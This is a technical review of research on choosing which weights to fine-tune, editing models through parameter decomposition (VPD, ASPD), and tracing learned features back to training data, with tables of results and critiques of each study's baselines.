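Most of the trained weights can't have been Super Weights in the original sense. The paper describes its selection both as ranking by size and as using activation spikes, but only 58 positions in OLMo-1B ever produced a top spike, so most of the weights in the larger sets must have been chosen by size. The experiment is therefore mainly about very large weights, with a few true Super Weights among them.

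### Curvature and coordination

Subramanian and colleagues explain the collapse partly by how sharply the loss bends at these weights. For a weight with input x_j and output y_r,

gradient = (∂L/∂y_r) · x_j

curvature = (∂²L/∂y_r²) · x_j²

If a Super Weight's input is M times the typical size, its gradient is M times as large as an ordinary weight's and its curvature is M² times as large. An optimiser that divided the gradient by the curvature would move the Super Weight only 1/M as far as an ordinary weight. The experiments used a version of Adam, which largely cancels out the gradient's size and so moves all weights by similar amounts. With M = 50, moving a Super Weight changes the layer's output 50 times as much as moving an ordinary weight by the same amount, and the increase in loss from curvature is 2,500 times as large.

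The measurements give this account only weak support. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, M averaged between 5 and 10 in most layers, which predicts curvature 25 to 100 times that of a random weight. The measured ratio had a mean of 2.48 and a median of 0.86, so the loss at the typical candidate was no more curved than at a random weight. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise in their estimates. They also hadn't shown that this model has Super Weights, so the test may be weak evidence about OLMo.

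Their other explanation is that LoRA coordinates its changes to a matrix. It changes every entry through two shared thin matrices, so the entries in a row or column move together, whereas training isolated weights leaves their neighbours fixed. But the random weights were just as isolated, and training them helped. Lack of coordination might limit how much a model can learn from a few weights, but it can't explain the collapse by itself.

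Even that limit is uncertain. The random weights scored 64.18% in a single run, below LoRA's 66.88% in the main comparison. But when Subramanian and colleagues repeated attention LoRA with ten seeds, it averaged 62.90%, which is below the random weights' score.

### Whether one learning rate suits every weight

All of these runs used a learning rate of 0.0001. If a step at a Super Weight disturbs the output far more than a step at an ordinary weight, the random control matches the number of trained weights but not the strength of the intervention. The model would keep its 60.65% at a learning rate of zero, so some small enough rate must avoid the collapse. The experiment doesn't show whether any rate would improve the model.

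Subramanian and colleagues report that training changed the selected weights by 8.19% on average, and more than a third of them by over 10%, which they consider too much. But Super Weights are about 58 times the size of their neighbours, so the same absolute step would change a neighbouring weight by nearly five times its own value. The random weights probably changed much more in proportion to their size, with no ill effects. The effect of a change on the output seems to be what matters, so the learning rate is the obvious thing to vary.

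### Selecting weights by pruning score

Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, asked whether scores designed for pruning could also be used to choose which weights to train. Their main score was Wanda's, the size of a weight times the norm of its input, and they tried training both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring weights. They also ranked weights by size alone. They chose each method's learning rate from eight values by the loss on held-out training problems.

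They trained two Llama models on about 17,000 arithmetic problems and tested them on six other sets. Every method except full fine-tuning had the same budget as rank-8 LoRA, about 5.6 million trainable numbers in the smaller model and 21 million in the larger. The figures are average accuracy:

| Weights trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.6% | 23.1% |
| All | 65.7% | 74.9% |
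| LoRA | 61.1% | 73.2% |
| Largest gradients | 45.8% | 76.3% |
| Random | 54.1% | 77.8% |
| Lowest Wanda scores | 55.5% | 72.7% |
| Smallest weights | 59.3% | 79.0% |

The random row is again an equal-sized control. Fine-tuning the weights with the largest gradients did worse than fine-tuning random weights in both models. Fine-tuning the smallest weights, which magnitude pruning would remove first, did best of the sparse selections. Combining low-scoring weights with LoRA raised the best results slightly, to 62.2% and 79.1%.

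Fine-tuning the weights with the highest Wanda scores worked poorly. It reached 44.9% in the smaller model and, after three passes through the data, only 26.1% in the larger one, where fine-tuning the lowest-scoring weights reached 72.7%. In the smaller model, the tuned learning rate was also two to five times lower for the highest-scoring weights than for the lowest-scoring ones, which fits the suspicion that important weights need gentler training. A Super Weight has both a large value and a large input, so it should have one of the highest Wanda scores.

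Ilin and colleagues suggest that low-scoring weights are easier to change without disturbing what the model already does. By their own algebra, setting a weight w to zero shifts the layer's output by a vector whose squared length is w²‖x‖², where x is the weight's input over the calibration text. Changing the weight by δ shifts the output by a vector whose squared length is δ²‖x‖², which doesn't depend on w. The layer's sensitivity to training therefore depends on the input, and the weight's current size matters only for removal.

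This may also be why fine-tuning the smallest weights works better than fine-tuning those with the lowest Wanda scores. A weight can get a low Wanda score because its input is almost always near zero, in which case even a large change to the weight would hardly affect the output. Ranking by size doesn't favour such weights. Ilin and colleagues note that an earlier method, PaFi, selects the smallest weights without using any data. Another method, GaLLoP, selects small weights with large gradients on the new task, which should also avoid weights with inactive inputs.

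The differences between sparse selections are fairly uncertain, since each result comes from one seed. Training the smallest weights of the 1B model gave 59.3% after one pass through the data but 43.6% after three, mostly because accuracy on one of the six tests fell from 90.5% to 25.0%. For each method, the table shows whichever of the two schedules scored better on the tests, which favours methods with erratic results. When Ilin and colleagues trained the 1B model on a smaller set of about 7,000 problems, the choice of weights made no visible difference, with 36.8% for those with the highest Wanda scores, 37.3% for those with the lowest and 37.1% for random weights.

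### Updating a reasoning circuit

Scoring parts by the effect of removing them may be the wrong way to find those worth training, but interpretability offers other methods. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for parts that would help a model reason correctly if their output were stronger. This is closer to what we need to know for fine-tuning.

Their method has three steps:

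1. Find where the reasoning goes wrong. For each maths problem, generate one correct and one incorrect solution. Feed the model longer and longer beginnings of one of them, letting it finish by always choosing its most likely next token, until one added token flips the final answer. In a problem about absent pupils, continuing "6 girls were absent, but" with "no" led to a wrong answer, while "the" led to a right one.
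2. Find the parts that favour the right token. Learn a mask over attention heads' queries, keys and values and over MLP neurons. A mask value of 1 doubles a part's output and 0 leaves it alone. Training the mask rewards a larger margin for the right token over the wrong one and penalises each part selected.
3. Train only the selected parts, for up to 50 steps, to increase that margin.

The researchers tested four models on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of the same school maths problems with different details. They also skipped the second step and let the training change any part. The figures are percentage-point gains over the original model:

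| Model | Share of parts selected | Selected parts only | Any part | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Training under 2% of the parts worked about as well as letting training change any part, so these small sets can be trained alone, unlike the Super Weights. But Prakash and colleagues didn't test an equal number of random parts, which might have done as well, as random weights did in *Super-Tuning*.

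Locating the decisive token improved results more clearly than locating the parts did. When the first step simply took the first token where the two solutions differed, training the selected parts gained only 2.6 to 4.1 points. Locating the decisive token instead raised the gain in all four models.

One reason to train only a small circuit is to protect the model's other abilities. With the better token choice, general test scores barely changed whether or not the researchers restricted the update. With the cruder choice, Gemma-2-9B's score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, fell by 4.0 points after unrestricted training and 0.4 after restricted training. This is some evidence of protection, but from only one model and one test.

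The comparison with LoRA is hard to interpret. LoRA trained on whole solutions, and its results depended strongly on the learning rate. With LoRA, Gemma-2-9B scored 85.0% at a learning rate of 0.00003 but 66.8% at 0.00005, well below the original model's 80.7%. The training and test problems also came from the same 100 templates, so the gains may be partly specific to those templates.

### Importance before and after fine-tuning

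Selecting a circuit before fine-tuning makes most sense if fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms the model already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a case study of how models track entities in a text, supports this view, and Prakash and colleagues built their method on it. Their models could already solve most of the problems, except Gemma-2-2B, which could solve about 41%.

Choosing which weights to fine-tune is harder when the model lacks the skill being taught, a problem that *Beyond Static Interpretability* calls a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The engineer wants to choose the weights before training starts, but a model that can't do the task has no mechanism for it that an interpretability method could find. A choice based on the model as it was before fine-tuning could therefore freeze the weights that the new skill will need.

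Its solution is to forecast each part's attribution score after fine-tuning. A short trial run, using 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate, moves the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. The method assumes that full fine-tuning would continue in roughly the same direction for K times the distance. If E is a part's attribution score and S is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights, the forecast is

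E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

The method averages the forecast over ten values of K because nobody knows in advance how far training will go. In a simplified example, the trial run lowers one part's score from 0.500 to 0.499 and raises another's from 0.100 to 0.104. The first part still ranks far higher. If the scores kept changing at those rates for 200 times the distance, they would reach 0.3 and 0.9, and the second part would rank higher.

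The main tests used Mistral-7B. One version trained the top 20% of individual weights. The other used LoRA and gave higher ranks to the matrices with higher forecasts. Here are the results on logic and arithmetic questions:

| How the paper chose what to train | Logic, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
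| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Scores before fine-tuning | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Scores after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Forecast scores | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The random selections match the forecast selections in size, including the distribution of LoRA ranks. Selections based on scores from the original model did no better than random ones on logic and somewhat better on arithmetic. Selections based on forecasts did much better than random ones on both when training individual weights. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that the choice of weights can matter for learning a new skill.

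Much of the benefit came from the trial run, before any extrapolation. The forecast mattered more on harder arithmetic, with numbers of up to seven digits or calculations of up to six steps, where performance with the other selections dropped sharply. Because S is the gradient of E, the formula approximates the score of a model whose weights are θ + KΔθ. An engineer could instead set the weights to those values and compute the score directly, a simpler calculation that the paper's comparisons leave out.

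The weak baselines are a reason for some caution. The arithmetic questions had seven options, so full fine-tuning's 15.7% is close to guessing, even after training on thousands of examples. The paper used one learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, so some of the advantage may come from selecting parameters that happen to learn quickly at that rate. CircuitLoRA, an existing method that uses circuits to guide LoRA, also reached 98.6% on arithmetic without the forecast.

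Studies with SAEs suggest that a model can look stable during fine-tuning while the parts it uses change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning have very high cosine similarity, but that the SAE features active in them differ significantly. This can happen because a few large values can dominate cosine similarity. For example, suppose two activation vectors share one component of 100, and the remaining parts each have length 10 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is still 0.99.

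In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that the original model's features remain relevant but that fine-tuning repurposes them. If so, an SAE trained before fine-tuning could still describe the model afterwards, though an importance ranking from before fine-tuning might be out of date. However, a change in which features are active doesn't establish that the task needs different ones. Showing that would require ablating the features before and after fine-tuning.

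### Blocking a part during fine-tuning

Another way to test whether learning depends on a part of the model is to freeze that part during training. After one training run with LoRA, Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions where it had changed the attention matrices most, then trained again with those positions frozen. OLMo-1B averaged 62.77% over three seeds with the freeze, compared with 62.72% without it. The positions that change most in one run are apparently not essential to learning the task, because training can use others.

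They also froze the parts of the LoRA update whose row and column numbers matched those of Super Weights in the MLP matrices, to limit changes to the signals that reach the Super Weights. This froze 6.8% of the trainable parameters in OLMo-1B and left the ten-seed average unchanged at 62.90%. But eight of the ten pairs of runs gave identical predictions, as did all ten pairs for OLMo-7B. Freezing more than 140,000 parameters would normally change at least a few of the 2,376 answers, so the freeze may not have taken effect. Neither experiment froze an equal number of random positions for comparison.

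Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, blocks directions in the activations instead of positions in the weights. Its purpose is to stop a model from learning something unwanted along with the intended task. If h is an activation vector and d is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, each training pass replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The later layers then receive nothing along d, and the gradient passing back through this point has no component along d either. The model can still learn the task, but only by using other directions at that layer. After training, the engineer removes the block and tests how the model behaves. A gentler variant would add a penalty such as λ(h·d)² to the loss, which discourages the model from using d without forbidding it. Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity in a similar way.

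If the model learns the intended task but not the unwanted behaviour while direction d is blocked, that is evidence that the unwanted learning depended on d. Blocking a random direction as a control could have little effect simply because it removes so little of the activation. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, while a direction that represents an active concept may carry far more. A fairer control would block unrelated directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along d.

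## Splitting the weights themselves into editable parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into small pieces that researchers can label, remove or rewrite. In one small language model, rescaling a single piece destroyed the model's ability to predict German and did little harm to its English. This edit needed far less German text than ordinary fine-tuning, but finding and labelling the pieces had already taken billions of tokens. When a later study applied the same method to much larger models, editing the chosen pieces was no more precise than editing random ones.

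### Why a feature does not identify weights

Concept ablation fine-tuning can block a direction in the activations without identifying the weights that produce it. Editing the weights is harder. Suppose an SAE feature has direction d in the residual stream. Two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so nearly every earlier neuron and attention head adds something along d, and nearly every later one responds to it, even if only slightly.

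An engineer can still turn the feature into an edit. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, then

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

adds nothing along d. The change has rank one, like a ROME edit, but it removes everything that W adds along d, whatever the input. If W adds to d for both German articles and Dutch surnames, the edit removes both contributions. A more selective edit would have to distinguish the inputs that W responds to as well as the direction of its output.

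### Dividing a matrix into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes each matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

For an input x, subcomponent c computes the number V_c·x and adds U_c, scaled by that number, to the output. Researchers therefore call V_c its read direction and U_c its write direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

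A small example shows what removing a subcomponent does. Take a matrix with 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, and split it like this:

W = [2 0; 0 2] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The semicolons separate rows. The first subcomponent, A, reads and writes along (1, 1). The second, B, reads and writes along (1, −1).

| Weights | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
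| W | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| W without A | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| W without B | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| W with its top-left entry set to zero | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |

Removing B changes all four entries of the matrix but affects only the output for the second input. Setting a single entry to zero, as ordinary pruning does, damages the outputs for both inputs. A subcomponent is therefore very different from a Super Weight, which is one entry of a matrix.

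The same W could also be split into two rank-one matrices that each hold one of its diagonal entries. Nothing in the weights favours either split. But if the model only receives the two inputs in the table, the first split needs one subcomponent per input, while the diagonal split needs both every time. The choice of decomposition therefore has to account for the model's inputs.

### How VPD chooses the pieces

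Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It looks for subcomponents that meet four requirements:

1. Faithful to the parameters: the subcomponents add up to the original weights. The remainder Δ makes this exact, and training keeps Δ small.
2. Minimal: each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.
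3. Mechanistically faithful: removing any combination of the other subcomponents, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Simple: each subcomponent does as little as possible.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and pass its activations to a second network. For each subcomponent at each token, this network predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should not affect the output, and 1 means that the output depends on it.
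2. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c, where r_c is between 0 and 1. If g_c is 1, the subcomponent stays in full. If g_c is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0.
3. Run the model with the masked weights and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones. Do this with random values of r_c, and again with values that gradient ascent has chosen to do the most damage.
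4. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce both errors, while penalising high causal importance.

The adversarial masks in the third step rule out decompositions that appear correct but aren't. In the small example, one could add a third subcomponent C and its opposite, −C. The sum would still be W, and switching off both additions together would leave the output unchanged, but switching off only one would change it. A method that removed all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once would not detect this problem. Random masks catch some of these failures, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that training with random masks alone left combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random.

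Subcomponents are simple partly because they are limited to rank one and partly because training penalizes those that matter too often. If a subcomponent is important on n tokens in a batch, the penalty grows roughly as n·log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent that matters on 8 tokens adds about 25.4, while two that each matter on 4 tokens add about 18.6 in total. Training therefore tends to split a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

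VPD had two predecessors. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used components that were each as large as the whole model, and used gradients to determine which ones mattered for each input. According to the abstract in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, it mostly recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. Goodfire, where several of VPD's developers work, also describes it as too computationally demanding to scale. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced rank-one subcomponents, the network that predicts causal importance, and random masks. VPD mainly adds the adversarial masks and the penalty on subcomponents that are frequently important.

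### How well the pieces reproduce a model

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model into subcomponents. These matrices contain 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. Processing each token required an average of 205 of them.

The original model's loss was 2.71 nats per token. Using all the subcomponents without the remainder gave a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero raised it to 2.94, the loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

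The third requirement held only in part. The test searched for the most damaging masks, but could remove only what VPD had marked as unimportant. The predictions moved 0.83 nats from the original ones after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, which is far worse than guessing every token with equal probability. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an unlimited search could add up many tiny interference effects that normally cancel out. They do not know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better training could provide more.

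They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders that used the same number of active parts. That comparison favoured VPD, which learns from the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually learn to match each layer's output. When the transcoders also learned from the final predictions, the best ones beat VPD under the conditions they had trained for. The figures below are for transcoders that each replace one layer:

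| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on the original model's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier replacement errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

These transcoders seem to have learned to fit a particular pattern of errors as well as what each layer computes. VPD's stability is the better reason to prefer it for editing, because an edit also changes the activations that later layers receive.

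VPD does worse at finding the same subcomponents when rerun with a different random seed. The best matches between whole subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. Read and write directions considered separately scored about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 on their output directions. However, VPD kept using about the same number of subcomponents when the researchers allowed eight times as many, while transcoders used nearly all the extra capacity and often split one feature into several. This suggests that VPD's subcomponents depend less than transcoder features on the number allowed, though they may well depend on the seed.

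### Pruning down to one behaviour

Even a short prompt needs hundreds of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to find those behind a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They froze the subcomponents and learned new causal importances for this prompt alone, penalising every subcomponent kept while rewarding a high probability for "her". They did this once with adversarial masks and once with everything outside the selection simply switched off:

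| How they selected | Subcomponents kept | P("her"), the rest off | P("her"), most damaging masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. The six also predict "her" for "The lady lost her crown". This explanation is appealing but seems incomplete, because the six give the right word a higher probability than the whole model does. Some of the remaining subcomponents support different predictions, and others suppress those predictions. Partly restoring the wrong combination of them reduces the probability of "her" almost to zero.

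This failure matters to someone who wants to edit the full model, because all the other parts are still running. Someone who only wants a tiny model for this one sentence could keep the six and leave everything else off. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier circuit research has the same problem, because many methods learn which parts to keep with all the others switched off together. The 150-piece selection is also incomplete, since the worst masks still pull the probability below the original 0.586.

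This kind of pruning doesn't produce a smaller model, because it keeps different subcomponents for different words. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) came closer to a smaller model in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They decomposed only the computation the same model uses to process CSS, the code that styles web pages. Their method needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. The predictions of a model made of these alone differed from the original's by about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 nats on every other language tested.

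Stored as pairs of vectors, the subcomponents would take up at most 6.3 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. But 0.6 nats is a considerable loss of accuracy, and Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't compare the result with a standard pruning method calibrated on CSS, such as Wanda, which could be just as good.

They also tried the opposite, removing the model's ability to predict CSS while keeping everything else. Deleting all 1,638 subcomponents would not work, because many are also used for other text. They instead shortlisted those that were often important for CSS and rarely for general text. One shortlisted subcomponent responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. In the examples they show, removing such a subcomponent made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

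### Rewriting a subcomponent by hand

A subcomponent separates when it acts from what it does, so an engineer can change one and keep the other. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Making "o" more likely after every colon would not work, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active on the first characters of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They picked one and replaced its write direction U with

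U′ = −α · u_o / ‖u_o‖

Here u_o is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength. The minus sign cancels the negative sign of V·x on emoticons. The edit left the read direction unchanged and required no training.

The edit made "o" much more likely in the right places, with limited side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA on the same matrix, rewarding "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalising changes elsewhere. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby words less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers had used the chosen subcomponent to find these training examples, so the decomposition helped LoRA too.

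Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. They also note that this was the first editing technique they tried. The result shows that someone can use a subcomponent's two directions to predict the effect of changing it, but not that editing this way is best when labelled examples are available.

Vigouroux and Sharkey made a similar edit in a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Deleting the subcomponents specific to these two lines erased the completions, while predictions on other text typically changed by less than 0.01 nats. Swapping the write directions of a "numpy" subcomponent and a "pandas" subcomponent, scaled to match, made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as"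 with "np". They tried the swap on only two pairs, and it worked on both.

Their decomposition needed general text as well as the two target lines. The small matrix W from earlier shows why. If (1, 1) were the only input, a subcomponent that read along (2, 0) and wrote along (1, 1) would reproduce the output perfectly. But subtracting it from W would also change the output for (1, −1) from (2, −2) to (0, −4). Vigouroux and Sharkey found the same problem when they decomposed the model using only the target lines. Removing any of the resulting subcomponents did heavy damage on other text.

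Redundancy still makes it difficult to erase knowledge this way. The decomposition favours using as few subcomponents as possible, so if two mechanisms do the same job, it may keep one and leave the other in the remainder. In a toy model that had learned the same copying task twice, many of the subcomponents had hidden duplicates. A rough test found signs of hidden duplicates for CSS but not for "numpy" and "pandas". Vigouroux and Sharkey also consider short memorised sequences easier targets than knowledge about the world.

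### Removing German with one number

A follow-up experiment in 2026 tested an even more limited kind of edit on the 67M-parameter model, using its VPD decomposition. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training changed only the scale factors on chosen subcomponents, which all started at 1. It could therefore strengthen a subcomponent, weaken it or reverse its sign, but could not create a new one.

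The training objective rewarded a higher loss on German, up to 10.83 nats, the loss from giving every token the same probability. It also penalised changes to the model's predictions on English. The experimenter varied the amount of German text from 2 to 2,048 tokens, put no limit on the English text, and repeated each setting with nine seeds. The baseline was LoRA on all 24 matrices. The experimenter tuned learning rates separately for each method and amount of German.

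The first version rescaled 16 subcomponents that an automatic ranking had linked to German. With little German text, it did less damage to English than rank-one LoRA did. LoRA caught up as the amount of German text grew, and eventually did better.

The experimenter had also mistakenly set the penalty to protect only English, when it should have protected everything except German. With 2,048 German tokens, both the 16-subcomponent edit and LoRA often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. Both spared computer code, although the training text contained no code.

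The subcomponents' labels suggested why the first edit had spread. Thirteen of the 16 labels described foreign or non-English text in general, and another mentioned German together with Swedish and Finnish. Only one mentioned German alone, for a subcomponent in the last layer's attention value matrix. The experimenter dropped the other 15 and trained a single number:

| What the experimenter trained | Trainable numbers | German tokens needed | Damage to other languages |
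| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of one subcomponent | 1 | about 4 | Italian; French and Spanish almost untouched |
| Rank-one LoRA, all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 | often severe |
| Rank-four LoRA, all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | 32 | less than rank one, but still present |
| Rank-one LoRA, the German subcomponent's matrix only | 1,536 | between 4 and 32 | large |

The third column gives the amount of German text needed to push the loss on German to chance while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1 nats. The last row controls for location by training LoRA in the same matrix. This helped somewhat but still damaged the other languages, so finding the right matrix was not enough.

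Training the single number produced two solutions. One reversed the subcomponent's sign, so that it subtracted from the output what it normally added. The other made the subcomponent enormously larger, which did more harm elsewhere. The figures in the table are for the reversed sign.

The damage to Italian was unexpected. A closer look at the text that activated the subcomponent showed that it responded to Italian as well as German, so its label was too narrow. Labels had helped the experimenter notice that 15 other subcomponents were too broad, but anyone relying on labels in this way would still have to test the edit on text that the label doesn't mention.

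### How much the German result shows

The edit required far more data than four tokens. Going by Bushnaq and colleagues' settings, VPD had already processed about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 passages, each 512 tokens long), a quarter as many as the model saw in training. If one token in 10,000 was German, about 1.3 million of them were German. A large language model then labelled each subcomponent from up to 30 passages of 41 tokens, which is up to 1,230 tokens for the German one. The experimenter acknowledges that this is in a sense cheating.

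Decomposing the weights first could still be worthwhile for an engineer who plans many edits, because one decomposition serves all of them. It would be hard to justify for a single edit, since LoRA can also remove German with 32 tokens. Four tokens are enough for the decomposition-based edit because someone has already chosen its direction before training starts, so training only has to set its sign and size.

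The comparison on French and Spanish also needs care, because LoRA's training objective included nothing about preserving those languages. Adding some French and Spanish text to the penalty might have fixed the problem. The single-number edit has an advantage when engineers forget to specify something the model should keep, which matters because they can't list everything. But the experimenter chose the German subcomponent after seeing the first edit fail, and did so for only one language in one model. Rescaling other single subcomponents, chosen at random or from among the 15 that were dropped, would show how much the choice mattered.

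The experiment also didn't test whether the model could regain its ability to predict German. Setting the scale factor back to 1 would restore that ability completely, so the rest of the model must still hold whatever else it needs to predict German. A few steps of further training might therefore restore the ability too.

Nor was there a comparison with SAEs. The experimenter considered one and found no obvious equivalent, since fixing one of LoRA's two vectors to a feature's direction leaves the other free to vary. The formula at the start of this section suggests a candidate, though. For a feature with direction d, an engineer could train only the number t in

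W′ = W + t·d(dᵀW)

Setting t to −1 removes what W adds along d, and anything below −1 reverses it. Like the German edit, this edit has one trainable number, but it doesn't decompose the weights. If it removed German as cleanly, the benefit would come from having a readable direction, and splitting the weights would be unnecessary.

### Larger models

All the successful edits with VPD's subcomponents have been in small models. When the VPD paper came out in May 2026, its developers described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a post carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Scaling it up takes a lot of computation. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance for the 67M-parameter model had about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model itself.

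Four months later, *Weights Read and Write Features* tested VPD on one matrix from each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It also introduced an alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which pairs each subcomponent with an SAE-like feature whose activation determines when the subcomponent is on. ASPD trains the features to reconstruct the residual stream and the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output, so training doesn't depend on a signal from the end of a deep model.

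The study measured readability by showing a language model five passages, four on which a subcomponent was active and one intruder. Picking out the intruder by chance would succeed 20% of the time. To measure editing, it trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, chose a feature, and removed the subcomponents that seemed to affect that feature most. The editing score is the ratio of this edit's precision to that of a random edit, so 1 is chance level:

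| Model | Intruder found, VPD | Intruder found, ASPD | Editing score, VPD | Editing score, ASPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were nearly uninterpretable. That would rule out an edit like the German one, which depended on finding a subcomponent with the right label.

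These results may understate what VPD can do. Its developers say that it needs careful tuning, and the study trained every method on 2 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion in the original work. VPD scored no better than random at editing even in GPT-2 small, which is not much larger than the model in which the hand edits succeeded. The editing test also requires changing one SAE feature, which suits a method that builds its subcomponents around features. However, giving VPD the same local training signal as ASPD in the study improved readability only slightly.

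ASPD's scores are the best evidence so far that splitting up the weights can help with editing a model of several billion parameters. However, the scores are relative to random edits, which are very imprecise. In Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits to a single feature changed that feature only about 5% as much as they changed the other features.

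## Tracing an interpretable part back to its training data

Researchers can find training text that speeds up or slows down the formation of a particular attention head, and have confirmed this by retraining small models. But the heads still form without that text. Other researchers use SAE features to choose training data, which often works better than using ordinary text embeddings, but most of these studies lack a clear comparison with random selection.

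### Being active on a text and depending on it

Suppose an SAE feature is active on LaTeX, the markup that mathematicians use for formulas. Someone who links this feature to a particular maths paper in the training data could be making any of three claims:

1. The feature is active on the paper.
2. Training on the paper helped to form the feature.
3. The model would lack the feature if its developers had left the paper out.

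Only the last two claims are about training, because the feature can also be active on a paper written after training, which can't have helped form it. The second claim can be true when the third is false. If a million papers each helped form the feature a little, leaving out any one of them would change almost nothing.

Measuring which concepts are active in a model is much easier than measuring how they depend on its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model whose output scores split exactly into contributions from named concepts, but the paper explicitly does not claim to estimate causal influence across trillions of training tokens.

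In the experiments that planted facts in chosen weights, researchers controlled both the data and the location. For a part that formed in ordinary training, the direct way to test whether a text contributed to it is to retrain the model without that text. Doing this for every text would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate the result.

### Influence functions

The usual estimate comes from influence functions, a tool from statistics. Suppose training minimises the average loss over N samples, and one sample z gets a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises

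(1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε·L(z, θ)

At the new minimum, the gradient is zero. Expanding it around the old weights gives H·Δθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The weights therefore change by about −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z). For any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test question, the rate of change is

influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

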